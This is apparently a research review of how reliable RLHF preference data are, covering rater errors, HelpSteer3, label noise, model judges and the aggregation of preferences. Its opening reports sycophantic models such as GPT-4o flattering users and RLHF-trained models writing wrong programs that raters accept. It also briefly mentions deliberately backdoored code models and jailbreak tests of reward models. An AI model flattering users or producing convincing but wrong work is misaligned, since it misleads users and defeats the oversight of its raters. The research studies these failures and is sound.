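Wen's students knew how to program, yet they accepted nearly half of the wrong programs that the model wrote after RLHF. Raters with more expertise might catch more errors, but Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different ability, so their results don't show how many more. More time would probably help. The answer key for the reading task came from three to five people who worked without a time limit. Checking hundreds of thousands of comparisons that carefully would be expensive, and even careful raters miss some errors, as happened with the model-written summaries in Casper and colleagues' survey.

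Another remedy is to have a second model write a critique of each answer. The rater then checks a list of suspected mistakes, which is usually easier than finding them unaided. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the rater decides between them. Wen and colleagues list both methods but did not test either. They note that Saunders and colleagues' 2022 study of critiques included subtle, misleading errors, unlike most work on assisting raters. A critic may also mislead the rater by inventing a fault in a correct answer or by missing a mistake, which is more likely if it had similar training to the model that made the mistake.

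Developers could also ask users to rate answers later, once they know how things turned out. A thumbs-up records how advice feels before anyone has followed it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes experiments in which people trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased, so immediate ratings are likely to favour flattery. This is a reason to try delayed ratings, but it doesn't show that they work. OpenAI did not include them among the changes it promised after the GPT-4o update. Delayed ratings would be more useful for a program, which either runs or crashes, than for career advice, whose outcome may take years and depend on many other things. Someone who accepts a false historical date may never learn that it was wrong.

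Dedicated tests are the best-developed remedy for sycophancy. The automatic grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built agreed with the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 examples, and its results clearly distinguish between models. But their test messages cover false, contested and unverifiable claims, with no category for true ones, so a model that disputed everything would get a perfect score for avoiding inappropriate agreement. A developer who trains against such a test also needs one in which the user is right.

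Tests of this kind can't find errors that nobody knows how to label. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on programs written by the RLHF-trained model. Developers who inspect answers by hand have the same limits as other raters. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o because flattery changes a model's tone, but a wrong program that passes every test they think of would give them no such warning.

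## How reliable are the preference data?

Even careful raters approve some wrong answers, so every set of preference labels contains errors. The number of errors depends on who the raters are, what instructions they follow and how the buyer cleans the labels. Developers of leading models publish very little about any of this. The best public evidence comes from one large open dataset and from researchers who bought their own data.

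### How developers buy preference data

Developers usually pay a vendor to recruit and manage raters. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a fairly small contract that costs about $500,000 and lasts six weeks, with a batch of labels every week. The buyer and vendor first agree on long instructions that set priorities and cover awkward cases. They use the early batches for calibration, and the buyer expects to throw away much of that data.

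By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model. If they are not, the deliveries still continue, and the team pays people to compare answers from a model it has little confidence in. The team cannot easily postpone the work because vendors book raters for subjects such as mathematics and programming weeks ahead. Labels also lose value as the model changes, since on-policy data work best. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never contributes to a final model.

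Demand for raters exceeds supply, so vendors favour large or famous customers. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data, which helps explain why so little is public. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody had released an open model with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

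The buyer also has to choose an interface and a scale. A five-point scale with a tie in the middle lets raters say that two answers are equally good, while an eight-point scale forces them to pick one. Researchers know little about how small interface changes affect the ratings. For example, Lambert says that users may consider a reasoning model less intelligent if it replies too fast.

Another open question is whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the answers. A separate rater might be less swayed by flattery, but the prompt writer would have to wait for that rater to choose an answer before continuing the conversation.

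### HelpSteer3-Preference

Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed open example, with 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. The prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT. Seventeen models, all available by August 2024, wrote the answers. Scale AI managed the raters for the three English subsets, and the translation company Translated managed those for the multilingual one.

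| Subset | Comparisons | Extra requirement for raters | Agreement after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None | 0.896 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | Relevant degree | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | Work in software engineering | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 0.857 |

Three to five people judged each pair independently. They chose a number from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie, and wrote a sentence or two explaining their choice. They could search the web but not use AI tools. They could reject a pair if both answers were very poor, and Wang and colleagues dropped any pair that at least one person rejected.

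For each remaining pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most. They discarded the pair if these differed by more than 2, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. Suppose five raters choose −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3. The rule keeps 2, 2 and 3, so the pair enters the dataset with a clear preference for the second answer, although two of the five raters clearly preferred the first.

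The agreement figures in the table are weighted Cohen's kappas, which count large disagreements much more heavily than small ones. The overall figure is 0.890, close to the maximum of 1, but Wang and colleagues calculated it after removing the ratings and pairs that disagreed most. This step alone can produce a high value. If three raters picked numbers at random, their ratings would lie within 2 of one another on about 28% of pairs, and keeping only those pairs would give a weighted kappa of 0.83.

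The raters were clearly not choosing at random, because reward models trained on their labels did well on tests with independently checked answers (see the results below). But the 0.890 is weak evidence of how often two raters agree when they first see a pair. Working that out would require the agreement before filtering and the share of pairs that the filter removed.

Agreement also depends on how much the two answers differ. When Soumik and a volunteer judged pairs of answers with the same content but different formatting, they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. A dataset builder can therefore raise agreement by pairing strong answers with weak ones, without making the raters more reliable.

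### Why raters disagree

Disagreement has several causes, and each calls for a different response.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | A rater gives a different verdict on seeing the same pair again | More time or more raters |
| Vague instructions | Verdicts change after the buyer clarifies a rule | Better instructions and examples |
| Close calls | Raters choose "slightly better" in both directions | Recording ties or the strength of the preference |
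| Fatigue or mood | Verdicts drift during a shift or after upsetting material | Breaks and checks over time |
| Taste | Each rater is consistent, but raters differ from one another | Keeping each rater's labels separate |

HelpSteer3 shows how hard it can be to tell whether ratings differ because of the raters or because of the answers. In the three English subsets, raters clearly preferred one answer in most pairs, and ratings clustered near −2 and 2. In the multilingual subset, they clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained the raters of the English subsets, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts. But the multilingual prompts were older and perhaps easier, so the answers may have been closer in quality.

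We can't tell mistakes from differences in taste by measuring how often two raters agree. Suppose 74% of the labels on a pair favour answer A. Two random raters will then agree 61.5% of the time, whatever the reason for the split. If the split reflects settled tastes, each person will give the same verdict again a week later. But if 90% of people really prefer A and a random 20% of labels are wrong, each person will repeat their verdict only 68% of the time. Asking some raters to judge the same pair twice is therefore more informative than adding raters.

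Buyers usually combine several labels by majority vote or by averaging, which reduces the effect of mistakes but hides differences in taste. If each rater independently makes a mistake 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time, and a majority of five 5.8%. But if 60% of people prefer A, a majority of five will favour A 68% of the time, so the vote exaggerates the preference.

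### What wrong labels do to the reward

Random mistakes make preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, but 20% of the labels are flipped at random. A then wins 74% of the recorded comparisons:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The Bradley-Terry model is fitted to the recorded verdicts, so it estimates the gap between the two scores as log(0.74 / 0.26), or 1.05, instead of log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20. The table repeats the calculation for other preferences.

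| True preference for A | Recorded preference | True gap in reward | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The better answer still gets the higher score, but the gaps between scores shrink unevenly. The fitted gap cannot exceed 1.39, however strong the true preference is. A reward model trained on such labels will barely distinguish a bad answer from a disastrous one. Lowering β, the weight of the KL penalty, would not restore the original proportions between the gaps.

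Collecting more labels does not solve this, because the recorded share settles at 74% rather than 90%. A developer who knows the error rate can reverse the calculation: (0.74 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.9. But the result is sensitive to the assumed rate, and assuming 25% instead of 20% raises the estimate to 98%. Researchers have also developed training objectives that allow for flipped labels, and methods that remove or give less weight to pairs whose labels look wrong.

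Real mistakes are spread unevenly. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers became less reliable as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. Labels on difficult questions may therefore be wrong much more often than the dataset's average error rate suggests. If most raters are misled by the same error, the reward model learns to give higher scores to responses that contain it.

### Can a rater's state of mind bias the labels?

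Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, discuss errors that many raters make in the same direction. They suggest that people who work under prolonged stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data from raters, and they had not yet run the pilot study they describe.

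Their argument starts from a simple average. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the recorded preference for that answer rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, which adds 0.12 to the comforting answer's advantage in reward. Under the usual formula for the best policy, with β at 0.1, this would multiply the odds of the comforting answer by 3.3 and raise its probability from 50% to 77%. The values of f and δ are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

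Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift, because the average would stay at 53%. It may not make the estimate much more precise either. If raters work in groups of 200 and their verdicts within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation for RLHF raters, but in surveys on other subjects, people in the same group often give similar answers.

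Psychological strain on raters could affect their labels. Raters might move between preference work and content moderation, which exposes them to violent and abusive material, or they might encounter upsetting conversations in the preference work itself. Most of the evidence of psychological harm comes from moderation, and little of it concerns people who compare chatbot answers. Upsetting conversations would have had little effect on HelpSteer3, because its builders filtered out unsafe material and told raters to skip requests for medical advice, including questions about depression.

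To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would need to follow individual raters and see whether their preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing material. Only vendors and developers hold the records needed for this, so the planned pilot uses public models instead. It would give 200 prompts, on subjects from grief to neutral facts, to three successive versions of Tülu 3 8B and measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that this would test only their measures, since a model can sound comforting for many reasons, including a deliberate choice by its developer.

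Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, give a mathematical account of when additional sources of labels help. In their setting, M sources each label a comparison in every one of K rounds of training. Each source may depart from the ideal preference probabilities by a total of at most ω over all the rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the policy's total shortfall against the best possible one is at most:

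√(K / M) + ω

With 10,000 rounds and perfect sources, going from one source to 25 cuts this from 100 to 20. If every source is off by 3 percentage points in each round, as in the stress example, ω is 300, and the same increase cuts the total only from 400 to 320. Shi and colleagues prove that no method can avoid a shortfall of this order in the worst case. They also show that treating biased labels as unbiased can lead to a far larger shortfall, which may grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their method weights the comparisons to prevent this.

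These are worst-case results for a simplified form of online learning, so a developer cannot use them to decide how many raters to hire. They suggest that once there are many sources, money is better spent on reducing the errors they share than on adding more.

### Labels from people and labels from models

The clearest advantage of labels written by a language model is their low price. HelpSteer3 kept three human ratings for each pair of answers, at least 121,000 in total. At a dollar each, these ratings would cost $121,000, compared with about $1,200 for the same number of model labels at a cent each. The estimate for human ratings is probably too low, because the raters also had to score each answer on five scales and justify their choices.

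A model judge isn't perfectly consistent. In Soumik's tests, reversing the order of the answers or rerunning the judge changed about one in ten of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts. A bigger problem is that one model's biases affect every label it writes. The different biases of a thousand people partly cancel out, whereas a judge biased towards markdown will favour it throughout the dataset. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* describes a search for biases of this kind that nobody has thought to test for.

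The judge can also pass its preferences on to the models it helps to train. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4, which labelled the widely used UltraFeedback dataset, tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of Tülu 3, for which GPT-4o wrote some of the example answers and judged preference pairs. If GPT-4o had learned a bias from its own raters, Tülu 3 could have acquired it without their involvement in its training.

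Wang and colleagues trained reward models on several datasets, starting each from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. RM-Bench and JudgeBench test whether a reward model gives the correct answer a higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training data | Who labelled it | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual subset | People | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3, English subsets | People | 79.9% | 73.7% |
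| HelpSteer3, all subsets | People | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM | People and models | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| Skywork | People and models | 73.6% | 64.9% |

The datasets labelled only by people did best, but they also differ from the others in their prompts, answers and size. No dataset in the comparison has only machine-written labels, and the research team was testing its own product. The tests mostly measure correctness, so they show little about whether human or machine labels better reflect what people enjoy reading. A fair comparison would have people and a model label the same pairs, then train one policy on each set of labels.

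The reward model trained on all four HelpSteer3 subsets had more human data than the one trained only on the English subsets, but it did worse on both tests. Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the English and multilingual reward models treat length and formatting.

Wang and colleagues also argue that human labels must still be valuable because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI continue to hire specialists. That hiring is weak evidence for the value of human comparisons in particular, because Lambert says much of the demand for human data now concerns writing prompts and difficult tasks. He adds that the balance between human and machine preferences in the latest models is unknown.

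Developers could try to combine human and model labels by having a model label every pair and sending only the hard ones to people. For example, the model could judge each pair in both orders, and people could decide the cases in which its verdict changed. If that happened with 10% of 100,000 pairs, the human labels would cost about $10,000 and the model labels about $2,000, compared with $100,000 for having people label every pair. But this method would miss any error that the model makes in both orders. Soumik's judges mostly preferred markdown in both orders, so people would never see those pairs. Developers would also need to have people check a random sample of the pairs for which the model's verdict stayed the same.

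For some tasks, developers can create preference data without asking for anyone's opinion. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter G. The developer generates one answer with that condition in the prompt and one without it, then labels the answer that meets the condition as preferred. A program can easily check the label. In narrow areas like this, such pairs can work better than pairs labelled by ordinary judgements of quality.

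### Do the instructions reach the model?

In 2022, OpenAI published its labelling instructions for InstructGPT, which explained over several pages how to rank answers by whether they were helpful, truthful and harmless. OpenAI later deleted the document, but Lambert recovered a copy and put it online. If a released model breaks a rule in OpenAI's current Model Spec, an outsider cannot tell whether the raters' instructions omitted the rule, the raters ignored it, the reward model failed to learn it or a later stage of training overrode it.

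Outsiders can trace a rule for raters much further with HelpSteer3, because Wang and colleagues published the instructions, the labels and results for the trained models. Under the instructions, length should usually not directly influence raters' choices, but if two answers seemed equally good, raters were to lean slightly towards the shorter one. Even so, 31.2% of the raters' written reasons contained words about length or detail. This does not prove that raters broke the rule, because the words counted included "thorough" and "detailed", which may describe the content.

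The reward model trained on the English subsets had clearly not learned the rule. When the right and wrong answers were both concise, it scored the right one higher 84.6% of the time, but when the wrong answer was longer, the figure fell to 59.8%. For the model trained on the multilingual subset, it fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The English raters may have favoured longer answers despite their instructions, or the reward model may have exaggerated a weak pattern in their labels, as other reward models have done.

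The labels also strongly reflected an instruction to raters of code, who had to consider whether programs had enough comments and followed an accepted style, as well as whether they worked. A reward model trained only on these labels chose the right answer on RM-Bench 94.0% of the time when that answer was longer or more heavily formatted, but only 52.2% of the time when the wrong answer was. It also did poorly on the programming questions, where only correctness counted. Wang and colleagues see these labels as a supplement to data about correctness.

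They then used the English and multilingual reward models to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Its MT-Bench score rose from 8.29 to 9.24 with the English reward model, which had ignored the rule on length, and to 8.81 with the multilingual one. But GPT-4 Turbo judged MT-Bench, and in AlpacaEval it gave more detailed answers a large advantage, so the extra points may partly reflect the preference for length that the instructions tried to discourage.

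Researchers can also start from the labels and work out what the raters rewarded. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that turns a set of preferences into written principles and uses language models to check how well those principles explain the labels. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a statistical method that doesn't need a list of suspected preferences. They represent each of the two answers in a comparison as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small neural network, a sparse autoencoder, represents each difference using about four of 32 learned features. A language model names the features from examples, and a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

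Raters' preferences can differ sharply between datasets. On Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, while markdown formatting raised it by 19. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets may train the model to do opposite things.

The same instruction can also produce very different data. Raters for two other datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received identical instructions to start conversations about values. In PRISM, 21 models wrote the answers, which differed mainly in tone, style and willingness to discuss the subject. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers meant to reflect different values, so the answers differed more in what they recommended. Raters can only express preferences about differences they see, so no wording of the instructions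 can reveal which values they prefer if the answers all reflect similar values.

Movva and colleagues' results are correlational, and their regression adjusts only for length. They also excluded the questions they could identify as having objectively right answers. On average, the features captured 67% of an ordinary reward model's advantage over guessing. At least one active feature matched the reason a rater had written for their choice in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

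Developers can correct problems they find in preference data. After Movva and colleagues relabelled the Arena examples in which voters had punished refusals of harmful requests, safety on RewardBench 2 improved by 37%, with no loss in overall performance. RewardBench 2 tests reward models, so the result does not show how a chatbot trained on the corrected labels would behave. A developer could run the same analysis on newly bought labels, compare the features it finds with the instructions given to labellers, and correct any mismatch before the contract ended.

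## What is lost when many people's preferences become one score?

Even if every label in a dataset records exactly what the rater wanted, the reward model still has to combine the labels of people who want different things into one score per answer. The highest score may then go to an answer that serves people worse on average than another would, and training on that score tends to give everyone the majority's favourite.

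### What a single score assumes

The Bradley-Terry formula treats all raters as if they assigned the same fixed value to each answer and chose with some randomness, so any disagreement between them counts as noise. Shi and colleagues make a similar assumption when they compare every source of labels with one ideal rater. This assumption suits questions about arithmetic better than questions about religion.

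The formula also limits which win rates can occur together. For any three answers A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must add up to zero. This is a case of the consistency condition in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024), and it is why two win rates of 73% fixed the third at 88% in the earlier example. If A beats C only 60% of the time instead, the order is still clear, but no set of scores reproduces all three win rates.

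Sometimes the majority's preferences don't form a ranking. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. Each person's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when we add up the votes. This is called a Condorcet cycle in social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. A Bradley-Terry model requires the three log-odds to add up to zero, but here they are 0.69 each and add up to 2.08. The best-fitting model gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for each pair, when the majority's choice actually wins 67% of the time.

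Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a reward model can agree with the majority on every pair of answers only if the majority's preferences contain no cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They also proved that, with at least three raters whose rankings come at random from a broad family of distributions, the chance of at least one cycle quickly approaches 100% as the number of answers grows. A language model can write an enormous number of answers, but real raters share many opinions, such as a dislike of nonsense, so their preferences may form fewer cycles than random rankings would. A cycle among bad answers also does no harm if everyone agrees that some other answer is better.

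The available measurements don't show how often real majorities form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports cycles in 4.7% of GPT-4o's judgements of three answers, 12.2% of Llama 4's and 15.3% of Gemini 2.5's, but these figures measure inconsistency within one model's judgements. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests one explanation: a model that switches between several consistent orderings will appear to have cyclic preferences once its choices are pooled. Switching criteria can also produce cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed them from the UltraFeedback dataset by comparing some pairs of answers on honesty and others on helpfulness. These results make cycles among human raters plausible, but they don't show how common or serious those cycles are.

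### A mild majority against a strong minority

A score can mislead even with only two answers, where no cycle is possible. Suppose 60 people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while another 40 value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone chooses the answer they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons. Yet B has the higher average value, 0.94 against 0.6, because the majority values B almost as much as A, while the minority gets nothing from A.

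As in Casper and colleagues' example of an evaluator who often overlooked the better action, if answer A wins 60% of its comparisons with answer B, its score is about 0.4 higher. If the starting model gives both answers the same probability and the KL weight β is 0.1, the best policy writes A 98% of the time.

More labels would not help. Suppose instead that the 60 people value A at 1 and B at 0, while the 40 value A at 0.9 and B at 1. A again wins 60% of comparisons, but this time it is also better on average, by 0.96 to 0.4. The two populations produce the same data, so no method that uses only the comparisons can pick the better answer in both cases.

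Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this limit in general form. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the rater is. In their example, a chatbot advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. The company trains the chatbot on users' feedback, so it mentions the grants less often. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who needed the information lose a great deal.

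They also found that if the data cover all pairs of answers equally, a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count instead of their average value. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the others. This is an old voting rule, and developers who train a reward model on pooled comparisons are using it even if they don't intend to.

Under this rule, the order of two answers can depend on a third. If we add an answer C to the first example, the 60 people might rank the answers A, B, C and the 40 might rank them B, C, A.

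| Answer | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

B now comes first, although A still beats it 60% of the time and nobody has changed their mind. The result depends on which answers the developer happened to include in the dataset. Raters also have a reason to lie. If the 60 people pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win again.

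Pooling is not always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the scores rank answers by their average value if people's departures from that average follow the same distribution for every answer. The distributions differ in the Pell Grant example because opinions about the grants vary far more than opinions about other advice. Average value also may not be the right goal, because it gives more weight to people who feel strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

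### How much average value can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average value users can lose. They define a method's distortion as the highest average value any policy could achieve divided by the average value the method achieves, taking the population for which this ratio is worst. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average value that was possible.

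In their model, people value each answer between 0 and 1 and choose with some randomness. A person who values answer x at u(x) and answer y at u(y) prefers x with this probability:

σ(b · (u(x) − u(y)))

A larger b means people more reliably choose the answer they value more. The randomness in their choices is useful because it reflects how much they care. In the first example with b at 5, the 60 people choose A only 62% of the time, since they barely prefer it, while the 40 choose B 99% of the time. A then wins 38% of comparisons, and the reward model correctly gives B the higher score. A scores higher only if b is above about 16.

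Some distortion remains, however many people take part. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(b / 2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

For example, suppose b is 5 and 20% of people value a special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other answer, so the comparisons don't distinguish it from the rest. But its average value is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

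The table gives the limit for three values of b, along with the highest distortion that RLHF can have when nothing restrains the policy.

| b | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Limiting KL divergence makes RLHF's worst-case loss much larger, growing exponentially with b. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which raters mostly compare two answers with a third, very popular one that the starting model almost never produces. The reward model fits these frequent comparisons but ranks the other two answers in the wrong order, and the policy can realistically choose only between those two. DPO has the same weakness in this analysis. The construction depends on a mismatch between the answers people compared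 and the answers the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be without that mismatch, so on-policy data may avoid the exponential loss.

Arena fits the same formula to its votes, so its top-ranked model could in principle be far less useful to the average visitor than a model further down. The bound also worsens if the site pairs some models much more often than others. Arena reweights its battles, which may correct for the uneven pairing, but no weighting can recover how strongly each visitor felt.

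All these figures are for a worst-case population. They show that RLHF offers no strong guarantee of average value, but they don't measure how much value a real chatbot loses.

### What Arrow's theorem does and doesn't prove

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 is the best-known result about combining preferences. It concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

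- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count breaks the second condition, as the example with answer C showed. Majority voting on each pair meets this condition but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert cites impossibility theorems of this kind as a mathematical challenge to RLHF, and notes that one reply is to assume we can compare how much different people value things. The rules covered by Arrow's theorem use only rankings. If developers knew that one person valued an answer at 1 and another valued it at 0.2, they could average the values and satisfy versions of all three conditions adapted to such numbers. But in RLHF, comparisons reveal those values only partly, and someone has to justify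 putting different people's values on the same scale.

The theorem shows that any rule based on rankings alone gives up something, but not how often the problem arises or how serious it is. It therefore doesn't prove that RLHF must fail or that every way of combining preferences is equally bad. The work on Borda counts and distortion is more informative about RLHF because it identifies the rule that developers are using and puts bounds on the loss.

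### Whose preferences go into the score?

The result of any rule also depends on who takes part. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected 8,011 conversations between 21 models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants talked mostly about values and controversial subjects, and rated the models' answers. They were far more varied than the usual pool of annotators, but still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English.

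The ranking of the models depended on who took part. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the United States than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since random samples of 100 people also gave quite different rankings. The ranking also changed with the subject. Claude 2 did well when people could talk about anything and badly when they chose a controversial topic, while the small open model Zephyr did the opposite.

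Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group pick one model for everyone. When only men chose, women and non-binary people tended to get a model they liked less. In the American sample, a panel of 100 white people appeared to serve the population as a whole better than a representative panel of the same size, but it served non-white people worse.

No choice of panel would have satisfied most people. The most popular model in the American sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when compared with three others. Four equally good models would each have had a 25% chance, so it was clearly popular, but most participants preferred one of the others. All the models date from 2023, and part of the disagreement must come from differences between individual answers.

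*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared what people want with what models write. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests, such as for travel tips or writing help. One was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B, and researchers had edited the other three to reflect different values. The values came from two scales that political scientists use to compare countries. One scale runs from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

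People in every country were spread widely over both scales. The 21 models' responses in English were almost always secular and in favour of self-expression, and only 41% of the participants' scores fell within the models' range. Responses in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way, though less strongly, and some models shifted towards traditional values in Hindi.

The 41% may overstate the mismatch. The main analysis leaves out every case where a participant chose the ordinary Llama answer, which is where people were content with what a model already writes. The models' answers were also scored by an LLM judge, which was 80% to 91% accurate on the edited answers. Still, a consistent lean across 21 models is hard to explain as judging error.

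### Alternatives to one score

The table shows how several methods would handle the two main examples if everyone always chose the answer they valued more and nothing restrained the policy.

| Method | Three-way cycle | 60 people against 40 | Average value for the 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | A tie, which a slight imbalance would break | Always A | 0.60 |
| Nash learning | Each answer a third of the time | Always A | 0.60 |
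| Averaged ratings | Depends on how strongly people feel | Always B | 0.94 |
| Personalisation with known tastes | Each person's favourite | A for the 60, B for the 40 | 1.00 |

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed dropping the single score. Its preference model reads two answers together and predicts the chance that a random person prefers the first, so it can represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The method then trains towards a policy that no other policy would beat on average. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither of two players can do better by changing only their own strategy.

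Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with three answers and three types of people. Each type has a strong preference between two of the answers and is indifferent about the other pairs, and together these preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a fully optimised reward model leads the policy to always give one answer. If the first type becomes slightly more common than the others, the policy switches entirely to another answer. The Nash solution gives the three answers 35%, 35% and 30% of the time and changes gradually with the population.

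Nash learning also achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, even with a KL limit. But when one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time, so the minority's preferences have no effect. Under Liu and colleagues' random rankings, such a winner becomes rare as the number of answers grows. With three raters and 10,000 answers, the chance of one is roughly 1%, leaving out constants and logarithms. Winners are probably more common among real people with shared tastes.

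One might want a policy's answers to match the split in opinion, so that if 60% of people prefer answer A, the policy gives it 60% of the time. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that no smooth choice of payoff in this kind of game can guarantee this match, even when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Nash learning can therefore keep some variety in the answers but get the proportions wrong.

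Distributional rewards leave the training pipeline largely as it is. The reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range alerts the developer to possible hidden context, and training can then use a cautious score from the bottom of the range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where some labels record which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, but the reward model's input doesn't include which criterion was used. They measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer when the prompt was a jailbreak, which is designed to get round a model's safety training.

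| Reward model | Labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score had half as many failures as the ordinary model trained on both kinds of label, but was two points less accurate. The experiment did not include training a chatbot. Caution suits a conflict between helpfulness and safety, but when groups of people disagree, it gives a low score to any answer that a few people hate, however much everyone else likes it. The width of the range also doesn't show who disagrees or why. Because the method learns from comparisons, it can't always distinguish a mild preference from a strong one.

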